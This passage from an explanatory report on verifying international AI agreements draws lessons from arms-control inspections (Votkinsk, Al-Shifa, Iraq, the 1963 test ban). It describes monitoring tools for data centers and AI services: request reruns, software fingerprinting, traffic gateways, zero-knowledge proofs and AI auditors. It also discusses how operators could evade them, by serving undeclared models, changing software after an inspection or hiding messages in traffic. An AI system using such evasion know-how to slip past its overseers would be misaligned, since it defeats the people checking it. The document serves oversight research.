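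A stronger check would extend the reruns described earlier for data centers. Inspectors would first record fingerprints of the weights they tested, the classifiers, standing instructions and rules for choosing which model answers. The provider would then log each request with its answer and the model used, and commit to the log. Inspectors would rerun a random sample of the requests, and the provider would have to explain any answer that didn't match.

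Anthropic already keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, so inspectors could draw samples each month, although Anthropic limits the use of this data to safety purposes. Rerunning the sampled requests would easily expose a provider that ran a different model for a tenth of its customers. If only one request in 10,000 went to an undeclared model, inspectors would need to rerun about 30,000 requests for a 95 percent chance of finding one. They would miss a private service that doesn't appear in the log, and would have to look for the computing power it uses.

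### How quickly a clean result expires

Mittelsteadt warns that an owner could change a system's software immediately after an inspection. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Fable 5 went on sale on June 9, 2026, and its safeguards changed within two days, so a test from its first day would have been partly out of date by the end of the week, even though the underlying model was the same. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of Amazon's finding. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both products for everyone. It brought Fable 5 back on July 1 with a new classifier, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The later Fable 5.1 was designed to allow some searches for software flaws, according to Anthropic's release papers.

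Equipment can also change faster than inspectors can check it. The Banbury center aimed to examine each relevant product at least once every two years. If a supplier sent out monthly updates, inspectors on that schedule could examine as few as one version in 24.

Mittelsteadt proposes two ways to notice changes between inspections. A device attached to the system could regularly compute a fingerprint of its software and send it to the inspectors, who would not need to see the code again. Or a sensor trained on the faint electromagnetic signals the system gives off when running approved software could flag unfamiliar ones. In one experiment, researchers used such signals to detect malicious software more than 99 percent of the time. But aging chips and nearby power lines also change the signals, and an AI model's varied inputs might too. A fingerprint is more precise, provided the device reads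 the running software and not a stored copy of the approved version. Both methods would also raise an alarm after every legitimate update, and neither could show whether the change mattered.

Continuous checking would therefore have to include the updates themselves:

- The supplier gives inspectors each update before customers get it, along with the source code and build tools.
- Inspectors repeat the build, examine what changed and retest any function the change could affect.
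- The equipment installs only approved versions and reports its fingerprint.
- For an AI service, changes to classifiers, standing instructions and the list of customers with wider access count as updates, even if the weights stay the same.
- Inspectors still open some units and rerun some requests at random, in case the reports are false.

This would need many more staff than Banbury had. It would also delay repairs, and attackers could keep using a flaw while inspectors studied the update that fixes it. An agreement could let suppliers install urgent repairs at once and submit them for review afterwards. But a cheat could then label a forbidden change as urgent, so inspectors would need a short deadline for the review and a way to restore the previous version.

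## Inspecting without exposing secrets

Inspectors who rebuild a supplier's software or rerun an AI company's requests see much of what those companies want to keep from their competitors. An inspector could remember some of it, such as a training method that halves the cost of a model but may take only a sentence to describe. If the armed forces use the same data center, the inspector may also learn what they do there and how to disrupt it.

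The inspectors' equipment is another worry, since a network tap or power meter could contain a hidden transmitter or a switch that shuts the site down. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper that MIRI published in June 2026, Cankaya plans for the worst case, in which the inspecting government and all its companies work together to steal the other side's weights, code and training data. They might use the inspection devices, stray signals from the machines, or inspectors and guards they have recruited.

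Governments can threaten to punish leaks. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would bind inspectors to secrecy and make leaking a crime. But punishment works only if someone can trace the leak, and inspectors may later take better-paid jobs with a competitor. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI developers earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to Leklem and Maheshwari. Arms controllers have also tried to limit what inspectors can learn, because a state can safely allow more access if inspections reveal less.

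### Twenty centimeters at Votkinsk

The INF treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the longer-range SS-25, which a factory at Votkinsk was still assembling. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters on similar railcars. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a history of the American inspections republished by the Federation of American Scientists, the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The second stage was 2.87 meters long on the SS-20 and 3.07 meters on the SS-25.

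From July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the factory and watched its gate around the clock, but they could never go inside. The treaty gave them this procedure:

1. They patrolled the perimeter and watched every exit.
2. They weighed and measured any railcar big enough to carry a banned missile.
3. They scanned the closed canister with an imaging device to find the length and diameter of the missile inside.
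4. Eight times a year, they picked a missile at random and had its canister opened, in case an SS-20 was inside an SS-25 canister.

Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. At first they used a tape measure and a measuring rod, and measured only cargo that might be as large as the first stage of an American Pershing II missile. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left the plant each week.

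According to FAS, the American imaging device, an oversized X-ray machine called CargoScan, was still not working in June 1989. Until it was, inspectors could see inside a canister only by having it opened. If 80 missiles left the factory in a year and ten were banned, opening eight canisters would have given inspectors about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one banned missile, by the sampling rule given earlier. If only one was banned, the chance would have been 10 percent.

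In February 1990 Soviet officials objected to CargoScan's safety, its operating procedures and its storage of data on magnetic tape. The objection to the tapes is understandable, because analysts can study a stored X-ray image of a missile for years and learn more from it than from a length measurement. On March 1 the Soviet side refused to let the Americans scan a railcar carrying a missile, and the two sides agreed to keep the railcar in a building under American watch. On March 9 the Soviet side took it away unscanned, and two more missiles left the same day, according to FAS. The Americans had the first canister opened and measured the other two railcars by hand.

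Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the treaty allowed CargoScan to do. By the end of the month, CargoScan was scanning railcars. Lifflander (2015), in The Moscow Times, calls the episode a rare low point in carrying out the treaty. UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) finds that settling such disputes often depended more on politics than on technology, mainly on the parties' commitment to arms control.

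Missiles left Votkinsk without their warheads. For armed missiles, inspectors could use a detector that told the SS-20 from the SS-25 by the neutrons their warheads gave off, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts. Inspectors needed the detector, like the scanner, to answer only one question, because negotiators knew exactly which two missiles had to be told apart. Inspectors under an AI agreement would seldom have such a simple distinction to make.

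### Covering what inspectors need not see

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses managed access because no single measurement can cover the many kinds of forbidden work a chemical plant might hide. During a challenge inspection, the inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether listed chemicals or their residues are present. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of rooms at random to inspect, or in exceptional cases admit only one inspector to a room.

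A state that withholds full access has to make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way. If a room contains secret electronics, for example, the state could keep the equipment covered but show that the room has no drains, chemical pipes or special ventilation. Governments have practiced these techniques but have never used them in a real challenge inspection, because nobody has ever requested one.

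Drug companies still objected to inspections under the planned protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. A plant's layout and operating conditions can reveal how a company makes a product. A swab from a fermenter might pick up a few living cells of the strain that makes the drug, and a competitor could grow more from them. Companies also feared that the public would read a visit as a sign of guilt. Daley notes that disputes over trade secrets helped defeat the protocol.

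Britain, Canada, the Netherlands, Brazil and other countries held trial inspections at vaccine and drug plants in the 1990s. They generally concluded that inspectors could gather useful information without learning commercial secrets. But the hosts had volunteered and presumably had no weapons program to hide. The trials are therefore better evidence on whether managed access protects secrets than on whether it detects violations.

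In a data center, managed access would work well for counting hardware. The operator could cover screens and labels while inspectors opened racks they had chosen at random. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, though it takes a lot of labor and can't be continuous. Inspectors would not learn what the chips were computing, because that information is on the screens and in the files that the operator conceals.

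### Turning a measurement into a yes or no

Nuclear scientists face the same problem with warheads, since a measurement good enough to identify a warhead may also reveal its design. They have developed information barriers, which take the full measurement inside a closed device and release only an agreed result. The device might compare the gamma rays from a container with a stored template, then show a green light if they match and a red one if they don't. In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos demonstrated such a device to a Russian delegation.

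Both sides have to trust the device. The host worries that it has a hidden memory or transmitter, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to show green. Random selection can help the inspectors catch rigging. Suppose the host builds 20 identical devices. The inspectors randomly pick ten to take home and dismantle, and one of the others to use for the measurement. If the host rigged five of the 20, the inspectors have a 98 percent chance of finding at least one. If it rigged only one, they have a 50 percent chance of finding it, but only a 5 percent chance of using it for the measurement. The host keeps the device that was used, in case it has stored anything secret.

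Some scientists would rather not collect the sensitive data at all. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a design that sends neutrons through the object. Nuclei of a given kind absorb neutrons strongly at certain energies. Slower neutrons arrive later, so a neutron's arrival time reveals its energy. The electronics would count only neutrons that arrive within agreed time windows, some matching the strongly absorbed energies and some matching other energies. Inspectors would get these counts, which should be enough to accept or reject the object, but the device would never record the full spectrum.

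These methods are harder to apply to AI chips. Dismantling a simple detector shows most of what is in it, but an advanced chip has billions of parts, and someone could alter its circuits in ways inspectors can't reliably find. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of chip-checking methods that found no single one sufficient against a highly capable adversary. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues therefore try to avoid any processor that both sides must trust.

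### A gateway that both sides can watch

Their proposed device would sit on every data link between a data center and the outside world. It would work in five steps:

1. The device removes hiding places for secret messages. It evens out the timing of the traffic and replaces freely chosen numbers in the technical headers with random ones that both parties helped to generate.
2. It computes a hash, the kind of fingerprint described earlier, of the content passing through.
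3. It sends only the hashes to the inspectors. A passive splitter in the optical fiber gives the operator an identical copy of everything sent.
4. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own records. Anything extra in the stream would expose an attempt to smuggle data to the inspectors.
5. Later, the inspectors select hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching records for checking in a secure facility.

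If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. The splitter is useful because it contains no software. The operator doesn't have to trust the inspectors' chips, because it can see everything the chips send.

The gateway is meant to stop the results of forbidden work from leaving the building unnoticed, and it can do so only if guards make sure that nothing leaves another way. It can't by itself stop an operator from doing the work inside. Users' requests are also free-form text, so a sender could hide a message in them. Cankaya and colleagues have published a specification, not a finished device. They expect a demonstration model to cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts.

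### Computers that release only a verdict

The records from step 5 contain everything the operator wants to protect, so the computers that check them must be unable to leak them. In Cankaya's plan, these computers have no outside connection. Several machines from different makers repeat each check and compare results, which makes it harder for one rigged machine to falsify a result. The facility releases only a statement in an agreed format, and the operator then wipes the computers' memory. In a similar plan, *If you can't trust then verify*, the statement would be only that an exchange with a model complied with the treaty and that a rerun had reproduced the recorded hash.

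The inspectors have secrets too. A test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and an operator who sees the questions beforehand can train the model to pass. The facility therefore has to hide the test from the operator, as well as hide the model from the inspectors.

The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AISI and Anthropic have demonstrated this two-way protection, as Harack describes in *AI Verification: Infrastructure for Prosperity, Governance, and Peace* (2026). The parties inspected the code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organization. The method can use confidential computing, a security feature of recent Nvidia chips that shields data while the chip works on it. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against the United States or China. That caution seems right, given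 the flaws in similar features described earlier.

To protect state secrets, Harack proposes a neutral data center that both sides oversee. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes whole AI data centers that are cut off from outside networks and output only short statements of compliance. Neither kind of facility exists. The second would work better for secret military projects than for chatbots, which have to exchange data with their users.

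### Proofs that keep the data at home

With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator wouldn't have to bring its data to a shared facility. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a color-blind inspector holds a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. The inspector hides them, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. The operator then says whether they were swapped. Someone who couldn't see a difference would guess correctly half the time, so 20 correct answers in a row would happen by luck only about once in a million tries. The inspector becomes convinced that the colors differ but never learns which ball is red.

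Similar methods can show that an AI model with certain hidden weights produced a certain answer. *NanoZK* (2026) makes a separate proof for each layer of a model, which lets many computers work on the proofs at once. Checking the proofs for 12 layers takes about 22 milliseconds. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies the idea to the training of language models. Its prototype took 41 to 59 seconds to make a proof, and checking it took less than half a second. The benchmarks used made-up numbers rather than real training data, so they measure the speed of the mathematics but not of a working inspection system.

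A proof also covers only the computation it describes. It can show that an operator followed the agreed steps on data it had committed to, but not that the other chips in the building were idle. Some claims also need evidence from outside the computer. In an example from *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), a company wants evidence that an AI-designed molecule has the claimed properties, which requires a laboratory test. Determining whether a model could really help someone make a weapon also requires outside evidence.

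Other questions, such as whether a program does what its documentation describes, are too loosely defined to express mathematically. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) has an AI auditor read the private files on protected hardware and answer true-or-false questions about them. Limiting the number of questions would limit how much the answers reveal. The inspectors still have to trust the auditor's judgment, and the operator has to trust the hardware.

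| Method | Status in late 2026 | What inspectors receive |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring and scanning at a gate | Used at Votkinsk | Sizes, weights and limited images |
| Managed access | In force for chemical weapons; untried in a real challenge inspection | Whatever is left uncovered |
| Information barriers for warheads | Demonstrated | A yes or no |
| Confidential computing | On sale and demonstrated for AI; doubtful against major powers | The result of an agreed program |
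| Zero-knowledge proofs for AI | Prototypes | A proof |
| AI auditor | Research system | True-or-false answers |
| Gateway for a data center | Specification | Hashes |
| Neutral data center | Proposal | A verdict |

### What a year of yes-or-no answers reveals

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if inspectors ask often enough. Suppose a device in a laboratory's data center reports every hour whether a training run is in progress. Each report is one bit, so the device transmits at most 24 × 365 = 8,760 bits a year. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.12 trillion bits, so leaking it at that rate would take about 128 million years.

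A cap on the number of bits the device sends protects the laboratory's weights very well but hardly protects its training schedule, which takes far fewer bits to describe. If the laboratory trains five times in a year, a rival needs ten timestamps (five starts and five ends) to reconstruct the calendar. Picking one hour out of the year's 8,760 takes about 13 bits, so the whole calendar takes about 131 bits, or 1.5 percent of what the device sends. From it, a rival could see how long each run lasted, how soon the next one followed and perhaps which ones failed.

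Daley warns that governments could combine such reports with satellite images and data on power use, hiring and publications, and could store the data and reanalyze it later with better AI. Daley describes a feedback loop in which a state that fears such analysis provides less data, leaving the other side less certain that the state is complying. Better software restores some certainty but also makes it harder to predict what else the data will reveal. The inspected state then assumes the worst and the other side asks for more access, so better monitoring could make an agreement less likely.

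Daley reasons that this loop would occur but doesn't show it happening in an AI agreement. It is not inevitable, because better analysis could also let a government accept less data. The CargoScan dispute began in much the same way, over a more capable instrument and what it stored, but the instrument was eventually used. Both sides in that dispute knew what an X-ray could show, whereas nobody knows what AI systems will be able to infer in five years from records collected today.

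Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy, meaning that inspection systems should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected party should be able to check what those systems collected, kept and passed on. The fiber splitter would let an operator check what a gateway passed on. Checking what a device kept is harder, as the Soviet objection to the tapes suggests. Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but cautions that it doesn't show a whole agreement could withstand a hostile state. These safeguards would not restrict what a government learns through its own spies and satellites.

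Changing what the device reports can also prevent leakage. If it reports hourly whether any *undeclared* large run is in progress, an honest laboratory's answer is "no" 8,760 times a year, and the pattern reveals nothing. The inspectors still get an alarm within an hour if there is a violation. In Daley's example agreement, the parties have to declare large runs in advance, so the inspectors would already know about those, but the laboratory's smaller experiments would stay private. The drawback is a more complicated device, which has to compare the chips' work with the declarations inside the building.

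A false alarm would bring back some of the risk of exposing secrets, because the laboratory might have to open its records to clear itself. A rival that wanted those records would then benefit from alarms, whatever caused them. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree beforehand on the steps of an investigation and how much the inspected side must disclose at each step.

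## Turning inspection results into a verdict

Inspectors report what they found, and governments then decide whether the other side is complying. In *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, Woolf (2011) calls this step "essentially a political, rather than technical, process", because information about another country's activities almost always leaves some doubt. Governments can calculate how much a result should change their minds, but they can't settle the decision by calculation alone.

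### What a clean inspection is worth

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a site is cheating, and an inspection would detect cheating 80 percent of the time. Among 100 such sites, 20 would be cheating, and inspectors would catch 16 of them. The other 84 sites would pass, including the four cheating sites that inspectors missed. After a site passes, the chance that it is cheating is therefore 4 in 84, or about 5 percent.

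The calculation is quicker with odds. A 20 percent suspicion of a breach means odds of 1 to 4. If compliant sites always pass, a clean result multiplies the odds by the share of breaches that the inspection misses, here 0.2, which gives 1 to 20. A second clean inspection multiplies the odds by 0.2 again if it is independent of the first.

| Suspicion beforehand | After one clean inspection | After two independent ones |
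|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 17% | 4% |
| 80% | 44% | 14% |

Two governments can therefore read the same report, reason correctly and still disagree, because they started with different suspicions. The same can happen within one country. According to a 1980s study by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations gave Soviet compliance with the SALT agreements excellent reports, while the Reagan administration emphatically rejected the agreements on the same evidence.

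Repeated inspections are often not independent. Suppose that half of the misses are bad luck, and the other half happen because the forbidden work is somewhere inspectors never look, such as an exempt military annex. A second clean inspection then lowers the suspicion from 4.8 percent to 2.7 percent, instead of the 1 percent it would reach if the inspections were independent, and further visits can never bring it below 2.4 percent. If the annex accounts for all the misses, the second visit doesn't lower the suspicion at all. The IAEA's visits to Tuwaitha in the 1980s had this weakness, since inspectors kept returning to the same declared buildings.

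A verifier learns more by adding a different kind of check than by repeating one already in use. At a data center that already reruns a sample of its declared work, for example, a power meter or staff interviews would reveal more than additional reruns.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose a monitoring system watches 10,000 sites, of which 100 are cheating. It detects 80 percent of the cheating sites and wrongly flags 2 percent of the 9,900 honest ones, producing 80 true alerts and 198 false ones. The system classifies almost 98 percent of all sites correctly, but only 29 percent of its alerts are true.

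A second, independent test with the same error rates would leave 64 true alerts and about four false ones, so about 94 percent of the remaining alerts would be real. It would also miss 16 more cheats, for a total of 36. To be independent, the second test has to fail for different reasons than the first. If a refrigerated warehouse's electricity use looks like that of a hidden AI site, it will look the same when the meter is read again next month, but a visitor would see the difference at once.

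When monitoring deters cheating, a larger share of its alerts are false. If it persuades 90 of the 100 cheats to stop, the system will produce eight true alerts and about 200 false ones. An agreement that is working well may therefore keep producing accusations, nearly all of them wrong. SIPRI warned that a system that put too much emphasis on guaranteed detection would "see too much" and undermine the confidence it was supposed to build.

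### A soil sample from Khartoum

On August 7, 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. Thirteen days later, American cruise missiles hit the Al-Shifa medicine factory in Sudan because the CIA had reported finding EMPTA, an ingredient of the nerve agent VX, in the soil sample described earlier.

The 9/11 Commission (2004) found that the White House official responsible for intelligence programs had at first warned, about a plant in Sudan, that "we will need much better intelligence on this facility". Other White House staff had written that al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, almost certainly had access to the nerve agent VX made there. Senior State Department officials believed they had received a similar verdict independently, but both verdicts were probably based on the same report and so did not corroborate each other.

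National Security Advisor Sandy Berger told the commission that he had considered what would happen if the United States spared the plant and someone used nerve gas in the New York subway two weeks later. This reasoning can justify action on weak evidence. If a missed attack would be 99 times as bad as destroying an innocent factory, a strike does less expected harm whenever the chance of guilt exceeds 1 percent. But the reasoning leaves out less drastic options, such as getting a second sample.

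The sample itself raised questions. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) reports that American officials suggested a laboratory had analyzed it about a month after collection. A European laboratory later added EMPTA to Sudanese soil and could recover less than 2 percent of it after five days. EMPTA breaks down into a chemical that should last for years, as the residue of sarin did at Birjinni. Samples from the ruins contained neither EMPTA nor that chemical. The factory's owner had commissioned these tests, so they are not neutral evidence either, but anyone could have repeated them.

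Sudan asked for a UN investigation. The United States opposed one and would not let an independent laboratory analyze its sample, according to Human Rights Watch. The burden of proof therefore fell on Sudan, and only after the missile strike. President Clinton and his senior advisers continued to defend their judgment, but the 9/11 Commission wrote six years later that no independent evidence had emerged to support it.

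### Empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In the same year, the United States suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear site inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri. A new reactor of the type North Korea had used to make plutonium would have broken a 1994 agreement between the two countries. This time the United States asked to inspect the site. North Korea said the site was for storing food and demanded $300 million for access. It later accepted food aid instead, and after the inspection it received 600,000 tons, worth about $300 million, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*.

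Fourteen Americans visited the North Korean site in May 1999. They spent two days underground, chose their own route, and measured and filmed every tunnel at the main complex. According to the State Department statement in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), almost all the tunnels were bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The department concluded only that the site did not violate the agreement "at present".

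That was a careful verdict. The visit was strong evidence that the mountain contained no reactor, since a team walking the tunnels would almost certainly have seen one. But it revealed little about North Korea's intentions, because a future reactor site and an innocent tunnel would have looked much alike at that stage. The State Department's spokesman said that construction had not reached the point where relevant equipment would be expected, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999).

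A second team found the tunnels unchanged and empty in May 2000, according to the State Department (2000). This made a reactor project less likely, although North Korea could also have abandoned one after the site was exposed. Critics pointed out that North Korea could still convert the tunnels later. No inspection could have ruled that out, and a verifier who counted the possibility as a violation would have to count every large tunnel as one.

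### Iraq's missing records

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. By mid-February they had carried out more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites and found only a few empty chemical munitions, according to UN News' *No illicit weapons found so far* (2003). But Iraq could not account for many weapons it once had. One Iraqi document suggested that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were missing. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, told the Security Council that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", but that the possibility remained, according to the UN record of the speech.

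Missing records are evidence of hidden weapons only to the extent that they are more likely when a government is hiding weapons than when it isn't. A government that destroyed its weapons in haste or lost its files in a war would have similar gaps. At Al Hakam in 1995, inspectors had ruled out the innocent explanations for the missing growth medium one by one, but in 2003 they did not have time to do the same for the rest of Iraq's old arsenal.

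The American commission that later examined the intelligence concluded that analysts had skewed their work "by requiring proof that Iraq did not have WMD" (weapons of mass destruction), as quoted in OnTheIssues' *Report of the Commission on Intelligence on WMDs* (2005). According to the Arms Control Association, the analysts presumed that Iraq was hiding weapons, partly because it had done so before, so they dismissed evidence that it had none.

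The presumption also made inspections useless as evidence. If an analyst assumes that Iraq could hide its weapons from any inspector, then inspections miss 100 percent of breaches. Each clean inspection multiplies the odds of a breach by 1, so neither four nor 400 of them would change the analyst's estimate. The assumption might have been a reasonable estimate of Iraq's skill at concealment, but it needed evidence of its own.

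The Security Council had grounds to make Iraq account for its weapons, since Iraq had accepted that duty after losing a war and had lied repeatedly. Iraq's failure to account for them could justify continued inspections or sanctions, but it was not proof that the weapons existed. In June 2003, Blix told the Council that inspectors had found no evidence of revived weapons programs before they left that March (UN News, *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq's weapons, Blix tells Security Council*, 2003).

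### Three inspections or seven

The 1963 dispute over a nuclear test ban shows how governments decide how much doubt to accept. American negotiators began with a rule of one inspection for every five seismic events that instruments could not identify. Soviet scientists said there were at most 60 such events a year in the Soviet Union, which would have meant 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were more, so the United States wanted up to 20 inspections, as its negotiator Arthur Dean explained in a letter (Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*).

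Better instruments then let the United States reduce the number of inspections it demanded to between eight and ten, and in February 1963 to seven. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. The Soviet Union never offered more than two or three. Although the American number fell because of better seismic data, the choice to inspect one event in five was a judgment about risk.

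Suppose that 60 events a year remained unidentified and inspectors chose among them at random. The chance of visiting at least one secret test would have been:

| Inspections a year | One secret test | Five secret tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 23% |
| 7 | 12% | 47% |
| 12 | 20% | 69% |

Inspectors would not have reliably caught a single test under either side's quota. They would have done better than the table's figures by choosing the most suspicious events, but the table still makes it hard to argue that seven inspections were safe and three were reckless. Dean objected to a small quota on practical grounds. He told the Soviet side that with only three inspections "there would really only be one", because the United States would never dare use its last and would argue endlessly over the second.

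The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had another reason to resist inspections. He later wrote, in a passage quoted by Burr and Montford, that inspectors would have discovered that his country was "in a relatively weak position". On July 15, 1963, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. The two sides settled for a treaty that did not ban underground tests.

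US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought the debate should compare a test ban with imperfect inspections to a world in which every country could test. He accepted that the ban carried some risk, but believed that such a world was more dangerous. A government that compares an agreement only with perfect verification will reject agreements that would have made it safer.

### "Adequate" and "effective"

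In the 1970s American officials called a treaty **adequately verifiable** if they were highly confident of detecting any militarily significant violation in time to offset the threat. New START, for example, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Under a treaty like that, ten hidden warheads would hardly have mattered by this standard, but several hundred might have.

The Reagan administration considered this standard too lenient. It expected the Soviet Union to break some rules even when doing so brought no military advantage, and thought that letting this pass would be politically damaging. It wanted treaties to be **effectively verifiable**, which meant also detecting smaller violations that called for a political response. Woolf notes that the two standards ended up quite similar in practice. Paul Nitze, an administration adviser and negotiator, defended the INF treaty in 1988 by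 claiming "high confidence, not perfect confidence". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2020), Nitze defined "effective" as detecting cheating before the cheat gains a strategic advantage, which is close to the older standard.

The standard also changed with relations between the parties. The treaty that the United States and Russia signed in Moscow in 2002 had no verification provisions. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld saw no need for them because he thought neither side had any interest in cheating.

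Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, argues that such shifts are to be expected because judging whether another state is cooperating is a political problem. In this account, states agree on verification when the main players want the treaty and think that workable checks won't cost too much. Opponents exaggerate the difficulties of verification to block a treaty. The history ends with the Reagan administration's announcement that a complete test ban was not a priority even if it could be satisfactorily verified. This supports Gallagher's argument, because it means that by then, at least, better seismographs would not have been enough to produce a treaty.

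But some technical doubts are real. A country can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. Daley notes that decoupling works, but that how well a cheat could use it depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock, the digging and the other traces a test would leave. Opponents of a test ban assumed these would all favor the cheat, while supporters stressed how much could go wrong.

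An honest doubt can also be mistaken. In 1958 experts from both sides agreed that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. New American data then suggested that they had been too optimistic, which set back the negotiations, but according to Burr and Montford the data were misleading. Gallagher's argument is therefore more convincing about where governments set the limit than about the doubts themselves, because measuring how often an instrument misses an explosion doesn't determine how many misses a country should accept.

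### Settling the standard for AI in advance

An AI agreement would face the same disputes. Daley expects that some objections will expose real defects, while others will look like engineering requirements but be meant to block the agreement. The parties could limit these disputes by answering four questions before anyone raises an alarm.

How large a breach the system must detect depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. The data center described earlier could hide about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP of computation a month, too little to train a rival to the best models of late 2026. The parties might accept that if their aim is to prevent a surprise shift in military power. They probably couldn't accept it if they want to keep any new model from helping to make biological weapons, because a much smaller model could be enough for that. The parties also have to decide whether several small training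 runs count as one.

An alarm that comes after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning", as Daley puts it. Suppose a forbidden run takes 90 days. If the next check comes up to 30 days after the run starts, experts need 14 days to examine the evidence, and governments need 30 days to act, at least 16 days remain before the run ends. If better methods shorten the run to 60 days, the same process could finish two weeks after the run ends.

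Under the American–Soviet treaties, each government judged for itself whether the other was complying, and a joint commission discussed disputes. Daley proposes a panel of experts whom both sides trust, which would keep its methods secret but publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are. Such a panel could establish how often a check misses a breach and how often it raises a false alarm. Two governments that accept those error rates might still disagree about a result if one was more suspicious than the other to begin with. The scientists who prepared the monitoring system for today's test-ban treaty worked together for two decades. AI is moving too fast for that, and Daley suggests short rounds of joint testing that could begin before any negotiation.

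During the Cold War, many American analysts thought verification was pointless because the United States would not respond to violations it found. Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as closer inspection and then loss of access to the other side's market. The response should also depend on how strong the evidence is. An alert with a 29 percent chance of being real justifies requesting records but not imposing sanctions.

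### Alarms without an accuser

Under most treaties, the process starts only when one state accuses another, and states have been reluctant to do so. Leklem and Maheshwari note that challenge inspections tend to go unused when the suspect has a powerful protector. They propose that unusual patterns in computing should trigger an inspection automatically. States could still request inspections, and inspectors would routinely visit the largest sites.

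When inspections are triggered automatically, no government has to face the consequences of making an accusation. Because most alerts would be false, a visit would carry less stigma. Automatic triggers would also solve Dean's problem, since nobody could hold back the last inspection in case a more serious suspicion arose later.

The main weakness of these triggers is the number of false alarms. The 278 alerts in the example above would require more inspections than the 241 that the OPCW carried out each year across the whole chemical industry before the pandemic. A cheat who learned the threshold could stay just below it. Governments would still argue, but over the threshold when they wrote the agreement instead of over each accusation. A trigger also responds only to the data it receives, so it would miss a site with no meter.

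A sensible system would have automatic alerts trigger the easier steps first, such as a request for records and a check by a different method. If neither resolved the alert, an inspection would follow without a vote. States would keep the right to request inspections for anything the sensors can't detect, including activity reported by defectors.

### What the commitments of 2026 check

The commitments governments and companies made in late 2026 contain little of this. On September 29, President Trump and six companies (Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) signed a one-page accord at the White House. The companies promised "robust internal controls" and agreed to work with independent auditors. They also said they would try to keep their systems from hacking others "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety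 controls* (2026). Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism and states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Congressman Ro Khanna welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency rather than to the companies' leaders.

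The auditors would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. This would help find accidents, but it would not reveal a forbidden capability that the designers intended. Even for accidents, the value of an audit depends on how much the auditors can see. If they would catch only 30 percent of breaches, a clean report would lower the estimated chance of a breach from 20 percent to only about 15 percent.

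The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9, signed by ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so a verifier would have almost nothing to measure compliance against.

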